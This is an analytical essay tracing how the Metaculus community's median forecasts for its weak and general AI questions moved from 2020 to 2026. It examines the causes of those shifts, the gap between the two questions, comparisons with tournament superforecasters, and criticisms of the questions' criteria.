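The table has no reading from 2020 or 2021, and popular accounts of those years are unreliable because they often mix up the two Metaculus questions. The early 2020 forecast of 2050 in The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* is explicitly for the weak AI question. The general AI question didn't open until August 2020. The forecast of 2036 in Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) is also for the weak AI question.

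80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says the median for the general AI question was 50 years away "as recently as 2020", which would put it around 2070. That is doubtful, because the figure may have the same origin as one in a 2024 chart by the investment firm ARK Invest. The chart, also based on Metaculus data, shows 80 years before OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and 50 years when OpenAI announced it in May 2020. The question opened three months later, so neither of the chart's figures can come from it.

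The later part of ARK's chart does fit the general AI question. It shows 18 years remaining when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and 8 years when GPT-4 launched in March 2023, which give forecast dates of 2040 and 2031.

A LessWrong user, Gabe M, gave a better clue to the starting value in a reply to Leong (2023), *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*. He posted a graph with a straight line fitted to the general AI question's whole history. The slope and end point he reported put the line at about 2054 in August 2020. Another commenter, gwern, pointed out that the data looked like an upside-down V, rising through 2021 and then dropping. A straight line fitted to that shape tends to run above the data at both ends, so the median probably started somewhat earlier than 2054. A starting median around mid-century is therefore plausible, while one as late as 2070 is unlikely.

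Nobody seems to have explained the 2021 rise well. Gwern found it odd because he thought that year's research had gone about as well as believers in larger models expected. The weak AI question's median also rose, from 2032 in August 2020 to 2047 in October 2021. A commenter on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) wondered whether forecasters were reacting to the lack of a GPT-4 announcement, but the commenter was guessing from the graph.

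### The fall in 2022 and early 2023

According to The Decoder, the median was October 2031, down from mid-2057 a year earlier. The article is undated, but it mentions GPT-4, which was released in March 2023, and the Lifeboat Foundation (2023) reposted it on 18 July, so it must have been published between March and July.

"A year earlier" probably means about March 2022. The Decoder gives October 2042 as the weak AI question's median at that point. Leong wrote on 12 April 2022 that the median had recently fallen by six years to 2036, which also implies about 2042 beforehand.

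On 20 April 2022, a commenter replying to Gaensbauer (2022) in *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* listed the general AI question's median as 2045. If that figure was right, the median dropped by about 12 years in a few weeks.

Several things happened in AI that month. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) lists three, in connection with the weak AI question:

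- OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which made pictures from written descriptions
- Google's PaLM, a large language model
- Chinchilla, a model and paper suggesting that developers had been training their models inefficiently and could get better results from the same computing power

The author wasn't convinced that these three developments justified such a large change. He thought four or five equally exciting things had happened in the past decade, yet these three had apparently halved the time remaining.

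He also suggested that some forecasters may have been reacting to one another's alarm rather than to the research, though he didn't claim to know whether that sort of thing moves forecasts. Many people who forecast AI on Metaculus read LessWrong, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had just announced that he expected AI to kill everyone, probably fairly soon. The post contained little new about dates, but its tone alarmed many readers. No forecaster in either discussion said what had changed their mind.

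Gwern placed the turning point in December 2021, before any of this, and couldn't think of anything that would explain it. Another commenter, dsj, replied that the data were too noisy to identify a month. If the median was still at 2057 in March 2022, dsj was right and there is less to explain.

The median kept falling, but more slowly. It was 2040 on 31 October 2022, according to Hadshar's comparison of AI forecasts, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* About two-thirds of the fall from 2057 to 2031 therefore came before OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, though ChatGPT often gets the credit for the fall.

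The rest came during the winter. By 24 March 2023, ten days after the release of GPT-4, the median was about ten years away. The Decoder thought progress in language models was the probable reason. One of Leong's commenters gave a more personal explanation, saying that news about AGI had sounded much like cryptocurrency hype before the public could use these models, and that only direct access showed that GPT-4 really worked. It isn't clear whether the commenter had a forecast on Metaculus, but many people who did may well have had the same experience.

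### Extrapolating the forecast itself

Gabe M plotted the predicted year of arrival against the date of each forecast. His line through the data fell by 5.5 predicted years per calendar year. He then drew a second line showing where the predicted date would equal the current date. The two lines crossed at 2025.77, or 9 October 2025, when the forecast would effectively be "today" if the trend continued.

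The forecast date was moving 5.5 years earlier each year while the calendar advanced by one, so the gap between them was shrinking by 6.5 years a year. On his line, the two would meet 2.54 years after March 2023, so the gap that month was 2.54 × 6.5, or 16.5 years. That would put the median at about 2040, but the actual median was about 2033. At the same rate, the actual gap of ten years would have closed in October 2024, a year earlier than on his line.

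The result was also sensitive to the data. Gabe M's first version had a slope of 6.5 years per year and a crossing point in June 2025. He got the October date after downloading the Metaculus data again.

At gwern's suggestion that the trend had changed direction, he fitted another line using only forecasts from 2022 onwards. It fell by 16 years per year and gave an arrival date of Halloween 2023, just over seven months away. The table compares both lines with the real median:

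| Date | Line through all the data | Line from 2022 onwards | Real median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April 2022 | 2045 | 2048 | 2045 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2042 | 2040 | 2040 |
| 24 March 2023 | 2040 | 2033 | About 2033 |
| 22 February 2025 | 2029 | Already arrived | April 2030 |
| 30 October 2025 | Already arrived | Already arrived | June 2033 |

The steeper line fitted the recent data very well but failed within months. The other line was surprisingly close to the real median in February 2025, but only because the median had barely moved since mid-2023 and the line had caught up with it. Three weeks after the predicted arrival date in October 2025, the median was still more than seven years away.

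One problem with fitting a straight line is that the median may not have fallen steadily. Dsj suggested that forecasters might have made one large change in early 2022, with little but noise before and after. A line fitted through a sudden drop always has a slope, but the slope depends mostly on how much of the flat part you include. Based on later readings, the fall seems to have lasted longer than dsj suggested, but it was certainly front-loaded.

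The lines also treated every year alike. Moving a forecast from 2057 to 2045 cuts the wait by about a third, but moving it from 2033 to 2025 would have meant that forecasters expected someone to announce the system, including its robot, within two years. Forecasters can become much more optimistic about a distant event without thinking it is about to happen, so the median was always likely to fall more slowly as it approached the present.

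A more basic objection is that forecasters can extrapolate too. Anyone in March 2023 who was confident that the median would soon be 2026 had good reason to forecast 2026 straight away. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* states the general principle: "Good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update." (A Bayesian is someone who revises probabilities consistently as evidence comes in.)

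The median fell for about a year, and someone who noticed the trend in April 2022 and bet on it continuing would have been right. Gabe M's graph was therefore reasonable evidence that forecasters had been reacting too slowly and that the median might fall further. It was very poor evidence about when a general AI system would be built, because it showed only forecasters' opinions, and the median could have reached the current date on schedule without anyone having built one.

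### Later again in 2025

Between 22 February and 30 October 2025, the median moved from April 2030 to June 2033. Measured from the 22 February median, the increase over the year to February 2026 was three years, though 80,000 Hours describes it as two.

Part of this was due to the passage of time. The February 2025 forecast gave a 25% chance of an announcement before 10 October 2026. Suppose a forecaster held that view, and by October 2026 had learned only that nobody had announced a qualifying system. She would remove the first 25% and rescale the rest, so her new median would be the date by which her old forecast reached 62.5%. The old forecast reached 50% in April 2030 and 75% in April 2038, so it reached 62.5% some time in 2033 or early 2034.

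By the end of October 2025, only eight of those 20 months had passed. If the old forecast had included about a 10% probability for those eight months, removing that probability would have moved the median by around a year, a third of the actual increase. Something else must account for the other two years.

This doesn't contradict the rule about predictable updates, which, strictly speaking, applies to the probability of an announcement by a fixed date. A median can drift later for years as long as there is some chance that a sudden announcement will resolve the question.

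FutureSearch compared published forecasts by well-known AI researchers and forecasters, and found that most of those who changed their dates during 2025 moved them later, as Metaculus users did. This group included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the *AI 2027* scenario and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. Only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours moved earlier. The forecasts compared were mostly about AI that can do intellectual work, so doubts about robots are unlikely to explain the whole shift.

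FutureSearch divides the changes into eras. Forecasters moved their dates earlier in the ChatGPT era, later when xAI, Meta and Google's Gemini were leading, and earlier again when Anthropic was. These eras summarize what coincided with the changes, but the author chose them afterwards and adds, "Take from that what you will."

### Earlier in 2026

FutureSearch also found that every forecaster in its comparison who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date, and it attributes Kokotajlo and Lifland's changes to Anthropic's rapid progress. The Metaculus median changed little overall, moving from April 2033 to September 2032 in the 17 days to 15 March, then back to February 2033 by 20 June. Changes of half a year over a few weeks are evidently normal for this question and don't need an explanation.

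Another event that might have moved the median was an update on 8 May by METR, which measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results. The median in June showed no sign that this had impressed Metaculus users.

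The large move came afterwards, when the median fell by nearly two years, from October 2032 on 26 July to November 2030 on 26 October. The spring's events are a weak explanation for a change that began so much later, unless many users were slow to return to the question.

The shape of the change is easier to describe than the cause. Compared with a year earlier, forecasters had roughly halved all three waiting times:

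| Chance of an announcement | Wait as of 30 October 2025 | Wait as of 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.0 years | 1.4 years |
| 50% | 7.6 years | 4.0 years |
| 75% | 19.6 years | 10.0 years |

The change therefore involved more than a few enthusiasts adding probability to the next year or two. Those forecasters alone could have made the 25% date much earlier while barely moving the 75% date.

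Metaculus users can propose "key factors" for a question and vote on their strength. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* preserves the list from 26 February 2026, when a war between China and Taiwan had 83 votes and strong American regulation of AI companies had 50. The page's labels seem to be reversed, since they mark both of these factors and a collapse in funding as making general AI arrive earlier, and more reliable AI agents as making it arrive later.

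Even with the right labels, these votes would be about future events that might move the forecast, so they wouldn't explain past changes. By 15 March, the median had moved by seven months, but Metaculus showed only one more vote for the war and two more for regulation.

### When the median moves but nobody changes their mind

In April 2022, the economist Basil Halperin asked under Leong's post whether existing forecasters had moved their dates or new people with earlier dates had joined. He noted that the number of forecasters on the weak AI question had risen from 284 to 354 in a month. Another commenter counted about 60 newcomers in the previous few days, so most of the 70 new forecasters had arrived around the time the median dropped.

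Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, so 70 newcomers among 354 forecasters could have moved the median by several years. If none of the original 284 had changed their forecasts and the site already used its present weighting, the newcomers would have made up 20% of the forecasters but had about 87% of the weight. The median would then have mostly reflected the newcomers' forecasts, even if everyone else still believed what they had believed in March.

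In reality, some of the 284 surely updated too, which would have put their forecasts among the most recent and reduced the newcomers' share. The headcount doesn't show how many did. Metaculus would have to compare the same people's forecasts before and after to separate the two effects.

New forecasters may be as well informed as existing ones. Halperin pointed out that in a market with real money, it doesn't matter whether the price moves because old traders changed their minds or new ones arrived, since both bring information. It matters more on Metaculus, because joining is free and exciting news about AI is likely to attract people who already expect AGI soon. The second commenter couldn't tell whether the newcomers had thought carefully or were following the crowd.

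The same could have happened on the general AI question. The commenter who recorded its median in April 2022 warned of an influx of forecasters but gave no number. Newcomers also make the change in 2025 hard to interpret. The number of forecasters rose from 1,499 in February to 1,741 in August, and the 242 newcomers could have carried about 95% of the weight if nobody else had updated. This time, however, the median moved later, so newcomers don't always bring earlier dates.

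Editing the question's criteria can also move the median. If Metaculus makes a condition easier, forecasters should predict an earlier date even if their views of AI haven't changed. If they don't notice the edit, the median stays the same but refers to different criteria. Either way, comparing medians from before and after an edit can be misleading.

The largest known rewrite of the question, which added the two exams, happened between May 2021 and the end of 2022, so it could have contributed to the rise in 2021 or the fall that followed. It probably wasn't the main cause of either, because the weak AI question's median rose and fell at similar times, even though its four conditions were essentially the same in February 2021 as they are now.

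The later removal of the 75% minimum for each MMLU subject made the general AI question's criteria slightly easier to meet. This happened between February 2025 and February 2026, when the median moved three years further into the future, so other causes outweighed any effect it had.

The remaining possibility is a change in the range of dates, such as the cut from 2199 to 2079 between October 2025 and February 2026. This wouldn't affect the median if the site kept all the probability beyond 2079 in a "later" category.

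But if 8% of the October 2025 forecast lay beyond 2079, and the site discarded that part and rescaled the rest to 100%, the new median would be the date by which the old forecast had reached 46%. The old forecast took a little under five years to go from 25% to 50%, so a shift of four percentage points would make the median about nine months earlier.

A shorter scale can also affect first-time forecasters. Someone who draws a wide curve without much thought will probably put more of it in the 22nd century if the scale reaches that far. The median moved only two months earlier when the scale changed, from June to April 2033, so the combined effect was either small or offset by something else.

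## Why the date is later than that of the weaker question

The weak AI question's median also fell sharply in 2022 and early 2023, but since mid-2023 its readings have stayed between 2026 and 2028. The general AI question's median has moved closer to it, from about twelve years later in October 2022 to just over three years later in October 2026.

| Date of reading | Weak AI question | General AI question | Gap |
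|---|---|---|---|
| About March 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | 15 years |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | 12 years |
| Spring or early summer 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | 5 years 9 months |
| October 2025 | September 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 9 months |
| March 2026 | February 2028 | August 2032 | 4 years 6 months |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

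The first and third pairs come from The Decoder, the second from Hadshar and the rest from Metaculus. The gap has narrowed since October 2022 almost entirely because the general AI question's median moved earlier by about ten years. The weak AI question's median ended up close to where it started.

The gap probably didn't shrink steadily. In November 2024, Metaculus showed 2 October 2027 for the weak AI question, and three months later it showed April 2030 for the general AI question. Those dates are two and a half years apart. Unless the weak AI question's median moved earlier between the two readings, the gap was smaller then than in October 2026, and it more than doubled during 2025 before shrinking again.

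The gap is also much wider at the late end of the forecasts. This table compares the dates by which each question's forecast reaches 25%, 50% and 75%:

| Point in the forecasts | Gap in late October 2025 | Gap on 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 50% | 5.7 years | 3.2 years |
| 75% | 14 years | 6.9 years |

Forecasters seem to think the harder conditions could be met fairly soon after the easier ones, but that at least one of the harder conditions might take a long time.

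### What the longer Turing test adds

Both lists include a Turing test, but the general AI question's version is much harder. Barnett's separate question about a long Turing test (question 11861) gives a rough idea of how much of the gap this explains. In the summer of 2025, Metaculus had these forecasts, taken a few weeks apart:

| Question | 25% | Median | 75% | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
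| Weak AI question | 28 December 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 9 May 2030 | 1,663 |
| Long Turing test alone | 12 August 2026 | 10 March 2029 | September 2033 | 174 |
| General AI question | 28 November 2027 | July 2032 | December 2041 | 1,741 |

The median date for the long Turing test was 22 months later than the median for Anthony's weak AI question, and the median for the general AI question was another 40 months later. By simple subtraction, the harder Turing test explains about a third of the gap, and everything else on the list explains the rest. The split is similar at the 25% and 75% points.

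"Everything else" means the robot, the two exams and the requirement that one system does it all. The knowledge test can't have added much to the gap between the dates, since leading models were already scoring close to 90%. It was less clear at the time whether they could pass the programming test. Longterm Wiki summarises an essay that judged GPT-4o and o3 to be nearest to meeting the language conditions and well behind on both robotics and coding. Models have become much better at coding since then, so most of the remaining difficulty is probably the robot.

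The one-third figure is only a rough guide. Only a tenth as many people had forecast the long Turing test as the general AI question. Under Metaculus's weighting, the newest 17 or so of those 174 forecasts would carry half the weight, so a handful of people could move the date by a year. The tests also differ. Question 11861 requires expert judges, which makes it harder than the condition in the general AI question, but it allows a text-only test, which makes it easier.

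By late October 2025, Metaculus's forecast date for the long Turing test had moved two months later, to 10 May 2029, while the date for the general AI question had moved eleven months later. Perhaps forecasters had become more doubtful about robots, but it's just as likely that few people had updated their forecasts on the Turing test question (11861), which had gained only one forecaster in that time.

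### The last condition sets the date

A deeper problem with subtracting medians is that the general AI question resolves only when a system meets every condition. The date therefore depends on whichever condition comes last, and nobody knows in advance which that will be.

Suppose a forecaster gives these chances (invented for this example) that AI will meet each condition by the end of 2030:

- 95% for the knowledge test
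- 95% for the programming test
- 70% for the two-hour Turing test
- 50% for the model car

If the four conditions are independent, the chance of meeting all of them is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.50, or about 32%. If AI has passed the other three tests in every future where a robot builds the car, the chance is 50%. In principle the chance could be as low as 10%, if no two conditions ever failed in the same future, but it's hard to see why passing one test would make AI more likely to fail another.

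A realistic estimate is between 32% and 50%, because better general-purpose models help with all four conditions, but some obstacles, such as a robot tearing decals, affect only one.

The example also shows that robot news should matter more to a forecaster than exam news. Raising the probability of success on each of the two exams from 95% to 100% would increase the combined probability, assuming independence, only from 32% to 35%. Raising the robot's probability of success from 50% to 70% would instead increase it to 44%. A new model with a record exam score should therefore barely change the date, unless it also improves robots.

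In this example, AI has at least an even chance of meeting each condition by the end of 2030, but the median date for meeting all of them is later unless the conditions are perfectly correlated. If two independent conditions each have a 50% chance of being met by some date, the chance that both are met by then is only 25%. The median date for meeting both comes when each has about a 71% chance, since 0.71 × 0.71 is roughly 0.5.

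Suppose that in summer 2025 the robot condition had the same forecast as the long Turing test, with a median of March 2029 and a 75% date of September 2033. If the two were independent, the chance that both had been met would reach 50% some time in 2032, and the general AI question's actual median was July 2032. So the 40-month gap between the medians doesn't show that forecasters expected the robot condition to take longer than the Turing test. They could have thought that the two were equally hard and that either might take longer.

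At the other extreme, if the two conditions were perfectly correlated, the robot or something else on the list would by itself need a median date as late as July 2032. The published medians are not enough to determine which case is closer to what forecasters believed.

Both questions have four conditions, but the weak AI question's pronoun test and SAT mathematics add very little delay if forecasters are nearly sure that AI can pass them. Its other two conditions are a video game and a Turing test, while the general AI question has a robot and a harder Turing test.

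### When nobody runs the test

A condition can also be the last one met because nobody tries to meet it. In May 2022, DeepMind published Gato, a single model that could chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm. One forecaster on the weak AI question said afterwards that, before Gato, their main doubt had been whether anyone would combine language tasks and game playing in one system. The forecaster had worried that the combination might never become an exciting area of research, and that the announcement would then come long after a focused effort could have succeeded.

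Gato removed most of that doubt, and the forecaster moved from 2034 to 2026. That is eight years, mostly because somebody had shown an interest in the right combination of tasks. (The forecaster also admitted to deferring somewhat to the community, which had been at 2042, so the earlier date may have been partly other people's.)

In the invented example, suppose that if AI can do everything on the list by the end of 2030, there is only an 80% chance that somebody will have demonstrated or credibly claimed it by then. The chance of an announcement falls from 32–50% to 25–40%.

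This kind of delay makes both dates later, so it widens the gap only if it is longer for the general AI question, and it isn't obvious that it is. Building a model Ferrari with a robot costs far more than having a chatbot play *Montezuma's Revenge*, but companies already want robots that follow instructions, while hardly anyone has a commercial reason to make their chatbot explore all 24 rooms of the game. The general AI question can also resolve through a developer's statement, without any demonstration.

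The forecast for the weak AI question may partly reflect the time until somebody runs a test. Its median was about two years away in both July 2025 and March 2026, even though AI systems improved a lot in between. Other explanations are possible, such as forecasters finding that judges were harder to fool than they had thought.

The rules don't require the weak AI question to resolve before the general one. Although it's unlikely, a system could pass the two-hour Turing test, the exams and the robot test without ever having played *Montezuma's Revenge*, which only the weak question requires. The general AI question would then resolve while the weak one stayed open.

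### A similar list and different forecasters

The questions attract similar numbers of Metaculus users, but people outside Metaculus have given very different dates. The best comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had predicted accurately in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts on AI and other risks.

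One of the tournament's questions, which was close to Barnett's, asked when a single system would be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level APPS problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* in at most 100 hours of play. The game replaced the robot, which surely made the list easier. Hadshar also ranks the tournament's question between the two Metaculus questions in difficulty.

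The forecasts below all date from 31 October 2022:

| Forecasters | List | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | Weak AI question | 2028 |
| Metaculus users | General AI question | 2040 |
| Tournament experts | Game instead of robot | 2046 |
| Tournament superforecasters | Game instead of robot | 2060 |

If Metaculus users had answered the tournament's question, they would presumably have given a date between 2028 and 2040. The superforecasters' date was at least 20 years later than that, whereas the Metaculus date for the harder list was only 12 years later than the one for the easier list. In 2022, the date therefore depended more on who was forecasting than on whether the list included a robot.

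The groups were small. Between 32 and 34 superforecasters answered this question, along with 23 or 24 experts, of whom only nine specialised in AI. The median forecast of those nine was also 2046.

A third group's forecasts support the same conclusion. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a team of experienced forecasters, gave a 31% chance by 2030 and a 63% chance by 2050 that an AI would be able to pass a very demanding Turing test against a human in the top 5%, with access to experts. A straight line between the two figures reaches 50% in about 2042. That is slightly later than the Metaculus date from a few months earlier for the full list of general AI requirements, even though Samotsvety's definition did not require a robot.

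One likely reason for the difference is that the Metaculus questions tend to attract people who already expect AGI soon. Many tournament participants had no special enthusiasm for AI, because the tournament recruited people who were good at forecasting or knew about some kind of catastrophe. Some tournament teams argued that Metaculus was too optimistic about AI.

The participants also spent months arguing with one another. Those who expected an early date pointed to recent progress and to the chance that larger models would keep improving. Their opponents replied that generalising to new tasks is hard, that training data might run out, and that the last part of the problem might be the hardest. The discussion narrowed the spread of the superforecasters' estimates for this question by 38%. The spread among the nine AI specialists grew by 35%, but one or two of them changing their minds could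 account for that.

The superforecasters earned their record mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics, and there is little evidence that their skill carries over to technology decades away. Their answers about AI were also not very consistent. In a survey after the tournament, about 26% of them gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072. The two extra years can't explain that difference, so some of it must come from the wording or the definition.

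Developments since 2022 favour the Metaculus users. The superforecasters' 90% range for the list began in 2035, which looks far too late now that leading models can probably pass both exams. Metaculus users' date for the harder list is now ten years earlier than it was in 2022, so they evidently think their old date was too late. But no AI system has met all the requirements on either list, so it's too early to judge which group forecast better.

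Experts give later dates when the definition is more demanding. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had a median of 2050 in spring 2026. The panel's definition required AI to outperform top professionals in non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. That is much harder than passing an exam, so the 20-year difference from Metaculus isn't due only to who was asked. Still, the panel's forecast shows that removing the robotics requirement from a definition doesn't necessarily make the date early.

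### Superintelligence before the model car?

Another Metaculus question seems to clash with this pair of medians. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) asks how long it will take to get from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI. In October 2026, the median was 28.1 months. Adding that to the weak AI question's median gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the general AI question. Taken at face value, these medians imply that AI will become superintelligent before it can build a model car, as the general AI question requires.

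People have pointed out this mismatch for years. A commenter on *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* couldn't see how weak and general AI could be 11 years apart when superintelligence was supposed to follow the first AGI by about ten months. Another replied that people had raised this inconsistency at least twice before. But if the ten months started from the general AI system and not the weak one, the forecasts only implied that the step from general AI to superintelligence would be very fast.

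The comparison with weak AGI is more troublesome, although the mismatch has become much smaller:

| Date | Gap between the two medians | Median wait from weak AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | About 8 years | 42.6 months |
| Summer 2025 | 62 months | 29.9 months |
| October 2025 | 69 months | 32.8 months |
| October 2026 | 38 months | 28.1 months |

In a comment under Leong's post, Christopher King called the March 2023 forecasts inconsistent. Teerth Aloke answered that the criteria were different, and King replied that the wait for superintelligence should still be at least as long as the gap between the other two dates.

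King's reply assumes that a superintelligent AI could do everything on the general AI list, including the car. If superintelligence only meant outperforming people at intellectual work, it could arrive before robots could do the physical tasks, and there would be no conflict. But the superintelligence question seems to require more, since its tags include RoboCup, a football competition for robots, as well as the Nobel Prize. Metaculus also has a separate question about a superintelligent "oracle", presumably an AI that only answers questions. In October 2025, the median wait for the oracle was 22.4 months, ten months shorter than for superintelligence. So forecasters probably expect a superintelligent AI to have physical abilities, and King's assumption is reasonable.

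Even so, his conclusion doesn't follow, because medians don't add up in the way he needs. In any one future, superintelligence can't come before a system that is able to build the car. But the median wait between two events can be much shorter than the gap between their median dates. Here is an example with three equally likely futures:

| Future | Weak AI | General AI | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots improve quickly, robots don't | 2027 | 2032 | 5 years |
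| Both improve at a moderate pace | 2028 | 2030 | 2 years |
| Chatbots stall while robots improve | 2035 | 2036 | 1 year |

The median dates are 2028 for weak AI and 2032 for general AI, four years apart, but the median wait between the two is two years. A forecaster who believed in these three futures could say, without contradicting herself, that superintelligence would typically come two and a half years after weak AI and, in each future, slightly after general AI.

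The forecasts are so lopsided that this effect could be large. In October 2026, the middle half of the forecast for superintelligence ran from 8 months to 117 months after weak AGI. In July 2025, Metaculus showed a 12% chance of a wait longer than 50 years and a 1.2% chance of one shorter than about a day.

How much the dates conflict depends on whether an early weak AI tends to come with a short wait for superintelligence. If the two go together perfectly, the medians can be added, and the median for superintelligence is January 2030. If they are independent, a rough calculation from the published quartiles puts it around the end of 2031, a year after the general AI question's median. It is later because a quarter of the probability in the weak AI forecast lies after 1 November 2029, which leaves superintelligence very little time to arrive by November 2030. Very long waits also push the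 median later, and no wait can be shorter than zero to balance them.

People who expect weak AI soon probably also expect fast progress afterwards, so the best estimate lies between those two dates, as does the general AI question's median of 8 November 2030. The October 2026 forecasts are therefore consistent with one another, though they suggest that superintelligence would come at about the same time as a qualifying general AI system, or soon after.

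The October 2025 forecasts are harder to defend. If dates and waits are independent, the same rough calculation puts superintelligence in about mid-2033, the same as the forecast for general AI at the time. If early dates tended at all to go with short waits, the calculation would have put superintelligence before general AI.

Such a mismatch can arise even if each person's forecasts are consistent, because the questions have different forecasters and Metaculus doesn't require the medians to agree. By October 2026, only 357 people had forecast the wait for superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for the general AI question, and the newest 25 or so would carry half of the weight. Those people may expect faster progress than the average Metaculus user.

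The difference is even larger on a question that only 41 people had answered. Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020) asks how long AGI will take after an AI passes the Turing test used in the weak AI question. In October 2025 its median was 1.3 years, while the medians of the two main questions were more than five and a half years apart. But that question opened in May 2020, three months before Barnett's, so its author can't have had his list of requirements in mind. About seven people would also carry half of the weight in its median, which makes it very weak evidence of how long it will take before a robot can build the model Ferrari.

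## What the date can and cannot be used for

Critics of the general AI question complain that its conditions are too strict or too easy. Ånestrand made both complaints in a February 2025 essay and concluded that the question was only a "rough proxy" for the arrival of AGI. The complaints are compatible because they are about different abilities. The question requires manual skill that office work doesn't need, but it hardly tests whether a system can keep a long project going, which is part of much office work.

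### Too strict and too easy

The robot condition is the main reason to call the list too strict. A system that could replace most accountants, programmers and lawyers but tore decals when applying them would transform the economy, yet the general AI question would stay open. Ånestrand thought AI might master all purely intellectual work before any robot met the condition, and he didn't consider robotics necessary for AI to be transformative.

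When he wrote, a Manifold market put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 47%, defining AGI as the ability to do any intellectual task a human can do. The Metaculus median was mid-2030. The two sites have different forecasters, so the robotics requirement in the Metaculus question may explain only part of the difference.

The Turing test can also hold up the question for reasons unrelated to ability, such as a chatbot's refusal to pose as a human.

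People who complain that the list is too easy point first to how short the tasks are. The Turing test lasts two hours, and a person needs a minute or two for a multiple-choice question and perhaps an hour for a programming problem. A system could pass all four tests and still be very bad at a longer job, such as moving a company's accounts to new software. That might take a person three weeks, and on day nine they might discover that an assumption from day two was wrong.

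The model car is the exception, taking about 30 hours to build, but its instruction booklets provide the plan. The builder never has to decide what to build or find out what a customer really wants.

Ånestrand's evidence was that OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level questions, when AI systems still couldn't work independently enough to replace all remote workers. Models have improved a lot since then, but the same kind of gap remained in May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete 80% of software tasks that would take a human expert 3 hours and 6 minutes. Three weeks of full-time work is about 40 times as long. Newer models may well do better, but a model doesn't need to work reliably for anywhere near three weeks to score 90% on MMLU.

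### How good are the replies?

One reply to the second complaint is that a single system that met all four conditions could surely do much else. The conditions have so little in common that building a general system is probably the easiest way to meet them all, and expert judges would probably expose a narrower one within two hours.

This argument is good on the breadth of a system's abilities but much weaker on the length of the tasks. Two hours is long enough to find out that a system knows nothing about cooking, but too short to find out whether it will remember in week three why it rejected a supplier in week one.

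Another reply is that the question needs measurable conditions, even if they are imperfect, so that somebody can settle it. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* relies on its creator's judgment instead. The market will resolve when the general AI question does. It will resolve no if he feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI, and yes if he thinks that would be absurd. If he can't decide, he may poll a couple of AI safety researchers he likes. In April 2026, the market gave a 76% chance that the Metaculus question is too weak, but only a handful of people had traded, and they were partly predicting how he would feel.

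A question can also be easy to settle but measure the wrong thing. In early 2025, traders on Polymarket and Kalshi gave OpenAI about a 25% chance of announcing by the end of the year that it had achieved AGI. An announcement is easy to check, but Ånestrand pointed out that the company might make one as marketing.

The reply about measurement is right up to a point, but the general AI question is itself less measurable than it looks, since administrators have to approve the Turing test and a committee can settle the question by a vote. Measurement also doesn't require short tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, suggests that planners watch for AI systems that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own. A Metaculus question could include a similar condition. Testing it would cost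 more than an exam, but probably not more than testing whether a robot can assemble a model car.

Barnett himself came to think his definition was out of date. He later wrote the question about a long Turing test with expert judges and recommended it as a clearer and more thorough definition of AGI. The newer question has no robot task, which addresses the complaint about strictness. It doesn't address length, because the test still only has to last two hours.

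Anyone who shares Barnett's later view should quote the newer question. In October 2025 its median was four years earlier than the general AI question's, though far fewer people had forecast it.

Both complaints remain valid as warnings about how to use the date. For someone who wants to know when AI will be able to do most office work, the robot condition makes the date too late and the short tasks make it too early. These errors could cancel out, but there is no reason to expect that.

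### Are forecasters answering the question?

All of this assumes that forecasters have read the conditions and are predicting when a system will meet them. Some may instead be giving a date for whatever they mean by AGI. They have little to lose, because nobody gets a final score until the question resolves.

The medians for the two main questions were more than three years apart in October 2026. This suggests that people aren't all simply forecasting "AGI", since the medians should then be about the same. But it doesn't show that they read the criteria, because the titles alone could produce a gap. Someone who had read only the titles would still expect a "weakly general" system to arrive before a "general" one.

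A better test is the clause in the weak AI question that allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data. Companies train their models on much of the public internet, where SAT exams are easy to find, and they rarely publish a full list of what they used. A strict reader would doubt that any leading model could be shown to qualify. Yet in October 2026 the median forecast was less than a year away. Either forecasters reasonably expect the administrators to be lenient about this clause, or many haven't noticed it.

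The "key factors" that users have proposed for the general AI question also suggest a looser reading. Metaculus displayed eight of the ten in March 2026. These covered subjects such as war, regulation, funding, computer chips and software agents, but none was about robots, even though the robot condition is probably the hardest to meet.

This evidence is suggestive, but only a small share of forecasters propose factors or vote on them. The two hidden factors could have been about robots. A war over Taiwan would cut off the supply of chips and delay the robot along with everything else.

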